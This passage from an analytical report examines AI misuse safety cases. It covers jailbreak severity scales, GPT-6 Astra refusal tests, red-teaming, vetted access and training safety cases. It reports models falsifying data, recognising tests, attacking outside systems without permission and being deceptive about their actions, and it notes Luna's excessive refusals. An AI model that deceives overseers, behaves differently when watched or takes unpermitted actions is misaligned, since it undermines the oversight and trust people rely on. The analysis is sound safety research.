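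| Overall result | Level 0 (informational) to level 4 (critical) | Low to critical |

In its version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, Anthropic adds the scores on the four axes to get a provisional level. Reviewers may not lower this level, but they may raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, for example because nobody can fix the weakness soon. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0, however easy it is to find and use.

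Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had used a jailbroken model to discover the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a higher level. The level would be zero today, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

On this scale, Amazon's technique would be at level 0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, even though the request was only three words long. If the comparison is wrong, the short and obvious request would count heavily against Fable 5. The rating therefore depends mainly on evidence that Anthropic gathered itself.

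The Forum scores each component from 0 to 3. Gain and scope measure how severe the jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. According to Tom's Hardware, a gain of 3 means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one without safeguards. A scope of 3 means the jailbreak works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign. The developer still has to deal with a jailbreak that scores 0, but its usual policies and security ratings should be enough.

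The jailbreaks the AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score high on gain, since they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. They might score 0 on ease of discovery, because the Forum gives that score to jailbreaks that require privileged access to find. The discovery score would have to rise if an outsider later found the same method or somebody published it.

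Both schemes measure gain against what is already available, so they share a weakness with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models. If attackers had jailbroken equally capable models from three developers, each developer could truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing to what attackers get from the other two, and all three jailbreaks would score zero. Anthropic's cyber scale has no fixed baseline like the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.

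### Severity levels in a safety case

A developer could use a severity scale to state when its safety case stops being valid. For instance, it might claim that no known jailbreak is above level 1 at release, and promise to restrict access within a day if one reaches level 3. The European Union's Code of Practice already calls for developers to describe the conditions that would undermine their justification, and severity levels would make those conditions more precise. An outsider could then check whether the developer had kept its promise.

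Anthropic has made part of such a commitment. It says it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. But serious harm would already have begun by the time a jailbreak was classed as that severe, so a safety case would also need deadlines for lower severity levels.

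The levels cannot replace an estimate of risk. Anthropic describes each one as "several times more serious than the last", without giving a multiple. A jailbreak at level 4 would be 27 times as serious as one at level 1 if the multiple were three, and 1,000 times as serious if it were ten. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model needs the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and a level provides none of these. The levels also apply only to jailbreaks that somebody has found and reported, so they are not evidence about the others.

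Software security already has a severity score of this kind, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of CVSS use and in two other schemes. One of these, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the near future. A similar estimate for jailbreaks would be more useful in a safety case than a severity level, but it would require records of real attacks, and developers publish few of them.

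Critics also object to developers judging themselves. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that Amazon's jailbreak was minor at most, but argues that Anthropic is trying to write rules that the whole industry may have to follow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have reported jailbreaks to developers, write that developers listen but dispute the severity of the findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A common scale would give developers and the people who report jailbreaks the same terms for discussing severity, but it wouldn't settle who assigns the score.

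The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its framework before then. Kumari, in *Explained*, writes that the framework is meant to give developers a common way to measure severity and see which weaknesses need attention. Developers don't need an independent scorer for that, but a safety case would need one, because a developer whose case no longer holds once a jailbreak reaches level 3 has a strong reason to score it at level 2.

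## GPT-6 Astra: a higher refusal rate and limited access

Anthropic released the same weights under two names, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected defenders. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under one name on 3 September 2026, but how much the model helps with hacking depends on who is asking.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also announces that Astra is the first model OpenAI considers Critical in cybersecurity, so the company could no longer argue that its model was incapable of the most serious attacks.

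### How OpenAI built the test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Automated attackers, AI models instructed to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models, wrote the prompts. Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data.

OpenAI tested the model without classifiers or monitors, so the 91.5 per cent includes only the model's own refusals, not blocks by other safeguards. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 88.4 to 94.4 per cent, which suggests that the test used a few hundred cyber prompts.

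The published rate combines the results for the familiar and unfamiliar attackers. Astra could have reached 91.5 per cent overall by refusing every prompt from the familiar attacker and only 83 per cent of those from the unfamiliar one. The actual difference between the two rates may be much smaller, but the rate for the unfamiliar attacker would be the better guide to new attacks.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol probably exaggerates the improvement, because the attackers wrote their prompts to defeat earlier models. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 10 per cent of possible jailbreaks, and their failures are independent. A tester who collects only jailbreaks that defeat the first model will measure a refusal rate of zero for that model and about 90 per cent for the second. OpenAI acknowledges this effect and says it expected the older models to score badly.

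The next table compares the two models on several tests. The first three rows give the share of prompts that the model handled safely.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak prompts | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Jailbreak prompts about severe biological risks | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Severe biological requests from users, red teams and synthetic data | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Cyber conversations from ordinary use (average safety score out of 1) | 0.983 | 0.970 |

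GPT-5.6 Sol handled about one in ten severe biological prompts safely in one test and more than nine in ten in another. Almost all of that difference must come from how OpenAI chose the prompts. Astra's large gain against cyber jailbreaks did not carry over to the cyber conversations that OpenAI took from ordinary use, where it did slightly worse than its predecessor (last row).

A high refusal rate can also reflect excessive caution. The smaller GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5 per cent of the cyber jailbreak prompts, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8 per cent. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

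### Why 8.5 per cent is not the failure rate in use

Astra failed on 8.5 per cent of the cyber jailbreak prompts, but how often it fails in use depends on what people send. Suppose it receives 10,000 malicious cyber requests. In 9,900 of them the user asks directly, and Astra refuses 99 per cent of these. The other 100 are jailbreaks as difficult as those in the test. Astra would then answer about 108 of the 10,000, or 1.1 per cent. If all 10,000 were such jailbreaks, it would answer 850.

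The classifiers and monitors in the released product may catch some of these answers. If they caught four-fifths of the 108, about 22 would reach the user. More would get through if the jailbreaks that defeat the model also tend to defeat the monitors. OpenAI tries to prevent that in biology by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, but it does not report how often the two fail together.

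An attacker can try again and reuse whatever works, so the 91.5 per cent figure is not the chance that an attacker will fail.

OpenAI ran a second test that comes closer to this situation. Automated attackers conversed with the model and adapted to its answers. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those in its training, which is better evidence of a general improvement than the rise from 59 to 91.5 per cent. But OpenAI had derived these automated attackers from its own red teaming, and it again tested the model without the rest of the system.

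### What testers found in the full system

Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra together with its safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's two criteria, which were that it unlock behaviour the policy prohibits and leave the model able to do the work.

This is a better result than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but OpenAI does not report how many hours the four organisations spent, so nobody can calculate an upper bound on how often such testers would succeed. A jailbreak that made Astra noticeably less capable might also have failed to meet the criteria. The card lists AISI, which broke GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in every round, as a tester of Astra's alignment and monitorability, but reports no attempt by AISI to jailbreak the model's misuse safeguards.

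Old cyber jailbreaks no longer led to qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models develop attacks from known software flaws. But OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place and continues to test them.

SecureBio tested Astra, with safeguards in place, on a separate set of biology requests. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless requests, up from 1 per cent.

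SecureBio's refusal rate of 82.9 per cent is also well below the 99.8 per cent that OpenAI measured for severe biological requests, even though SecureBio tested a configuration with safeguards. The two organisations may have used different standards for which requests a model should refuse. SecureBio also notes that the answers a model gives when it does not refuse can vary a lot in how dangerous they are. A developer that used either figure in a safety case would have to explain why the requests tested were representative of the threat.

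### The release argument after the Critical judgement

In its case for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI claimed that the model could not carry out the most serious attacks, and this was the one part of the case that did not depend on safeguards. Tests showed that this claim does not hold for Astra. When OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The browser build lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

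OpenAI judged Astra Critical even though Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. It concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", nearly the same words it had used for GPT-5.6 Sol. That conclusion depends much more on the safeguards than it did for Sol, because their complete failure would expose abilities that OpenAI believed Sol lacked.

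For biology, OpenAI still makes an inability argument about Critical, the highest level of risk. Refusals can hide a model's capabilities, as they did with gpt-oss. Astra scored 63.3 per cent on one test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, but 90 per cent if every refusal counted as correct. OpenAI uses the higher, more cautious figure for its judgement about novices. For the Critical level, it also tested a version of the model that does not refuse, and no score reached the thresholds.

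Because of the Critical judgement, the release argument also had to cover harmful actions that Astra takes on its own. OpenAI says its safeguards must contain these actions as well as stop malicious users. A refusal rate is evidence only about stopping malicious users, because a model that acts without authorisation has no malicious request to refuse.

### Different limits for different users

The table summarises how OpenAI treats cybersecurity requests from different users.

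| User | Treatment of cybersecurity requests |
|---|---|
| Account that OpenAI considers higher-risk | Astra refuses most dual-use requests, and monitors take more of the user's activity into account. |
| Ordinary user | Astra refuses prohibited requests, and monitors also block large-scale searches for flaws and the development of chained exploits. |
| Vetted defender with Daybreak Blue access | Astra helps to find, confirm and repair flaws, and can write exploits that demonstrate them. |
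| Small group of initial testers | They had access for advanced cybersecurity work before Daybreak Blue users did. |

For the first group, OpenAI trained the model to apply a stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for particular accounts. Vetted defenders get a looser one through Daybreak Blue. With it, Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4 to 92 per cent on tasks that required a demonstration exploit, and from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent on authorised simulated attacks.

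Some limits remain even for vetted users. With Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a separate, more varied set of cyber requests. OpenAI considers this consistent with its aim of supporting defensive work without allowing everything else.

Given these figures, stating Astra's refusal rate without specifying the user group is misleading. A safety case could reasonably claim that the public will seldom get a working exploit from the model, but this claim would be false for vetted defenders, because Astra is designed to give them that help. For vetted defenders, the developer has to show that the people using those accounts are who they claim to be and use the help as agreed.

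### What evidence identity checks need

Suppose 1,000 people apply for vetted access and 20 of them are attackers. If the checks turn away 90 per cent of the attackers, two get in. They can then obtain demonstration exploits that Astra would almost never write for the public. Better refusal training would not stop them, because OpenAI has told the model to help vetted users.

The developer therefore needs to know how often impostors pass its checks. It could ask a red team to apply under invented names or through sham companies, much as the second red team in Clymer and colleagues' safety case tries to get around account bans. If 300 independent applications all failed, the developer could claim, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1 per cent succeed. That figure would not cover criminals with forged or stolen documents, which testers cannot legally use. The developer would also need to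 stop rejected applicants from applying again under another name.

Even good checks before granting access do not stop an attacker who takes over an account that has already passed them. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it considers, and it requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. To support a safety case, OpenAI would have to measure how often attackers take over such accounts and how much they obtain before anyone notices.

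Users can be honest about who they are and still misuse the model. A qualified security tester might attack a company that has not hired them, or sell a flaw instead of reporting it. The developer could ask for proof that the user is allowed to test a target and compare the model's later activity with that permission. OpenAI says it keeps monitoring vetted users and includes work outside an approved scope in its threat model. The public card describes these controls but gives no figures for impostors who were given access, stolen accounts or unauthorised use.

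OpenAI can apply its stricter treatment only after it has recognised an account as risky. If it needs 20 suspicious requests to do so, an attacker who needs 15 answers may finish under the ordinary rules. An attacker can also spread requests across new accounts, which Sun and colleagues found very hard to counter when a developer cannot link the accounts. Companies that build products on Astra can attach an identifier to each of their users so that OpenAI can restrict one person. If a company omits the identifier, OpenAI has less information about who is sending the requests.

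Vetting can wrongly reject legitimate applicants. A small hospital or an independent researcher may have a good reason to test software but lack the paperwork of a large security firm. OpenAI lets individuals as well as organisations apply, and is expanding access in phases. A safety case that relies on limited access should report how many legitimate applicants the checks reject, just as one that relies on a classifier should report the harmless requests the classifier blocks.

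### Whether the model behaves in tests as it does in use

All of these tests rely on Astra treating a tester's request like anyone else's. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, its measured refusal rate will be too high. The measured rate can also be too low if a model helps with a harmful request because it thinks no real harm will result.

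Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of such awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples of Astra's written reasoning at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's share was 50.6 per cent. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because Astra so often recognised the tests and partly because Apollo had only three days.

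OpenAI tried to make its own test harder to recognise by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57 per cent when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion. Voiced suspicion therefore does not explain Astra's better result, though a model may notice a test without writing that it has.

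AISI's results illustrate the opposite risk. It placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI could not tell how far this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that a target is fake, the test overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly called parts of their environment simulated and then acted against real systems.

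These tests measured how Astra behaves on its own initiative, not whether it refuses malicious users more often when it recognises a test. If, for example, it recognised 40 per cent of the cyber jailbreak prompts as tests and refused 99 per cent of those, it would have to refuse 86.5 per cent of the rest to produce the published average.

A developer could measure the effect by writing two versions of each harmful request, one that resembles a test and one that resembles ordinary use, and comparing the refusal rates. It could also compare the refusal rate in its tests with the rate for similar requests from real users after release. Checking the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is less reliable, especially because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

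### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, the same month Astra came out, OpenAI proposed safety cases for an earlier stage of development. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

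The documents would cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, isolates it from outside systems, and monitors its actions. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and the team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and each could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, and the developer would have a plan for stopping all affected runs if a new problem undermined the case. Auditors would get enough access to check the argument, and the public would learn the results of investigations into serious incidents.

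IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Developers would also need to be able to trace any later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data for another model.

This kind of safety case addresses the danger that a model in training will break out of its test environment or attack other systems, rather than misuse by users. The public isn't sending requests during training, so evidence that the model refuses malicious users would be of little use. The developer needs to know whether the isolation holds when capable models try to escape, and how much known misbehaviour its monitors catch. It is deciding whether to continue training, not whether to release the model.

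The dissenting report would be just as useful in a case about misuse. A dissenter could challenge the experts' estimate of the number of attackers, a job nobody has in Clymer and colleagues' example. At OpenAI, the dissenter could ask how many impostors might pass the Daybreak checks. But the dissenter would still work for the developer, so the report would not replace an outside review.

The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the proposal would be enough but considers it far better than current practice if OpenAI carries it out in full. According to the Wall Street Journal account he quotes, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month because the model was more deceptive about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra and more willing to go ahead without permission. Better refusals of malicious requests would not have fixed either problem.

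OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring while training a model. As more people get access, it relies increasingly on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common standards for the industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. At the first level, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although its chief scientist concedes the values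 are hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.
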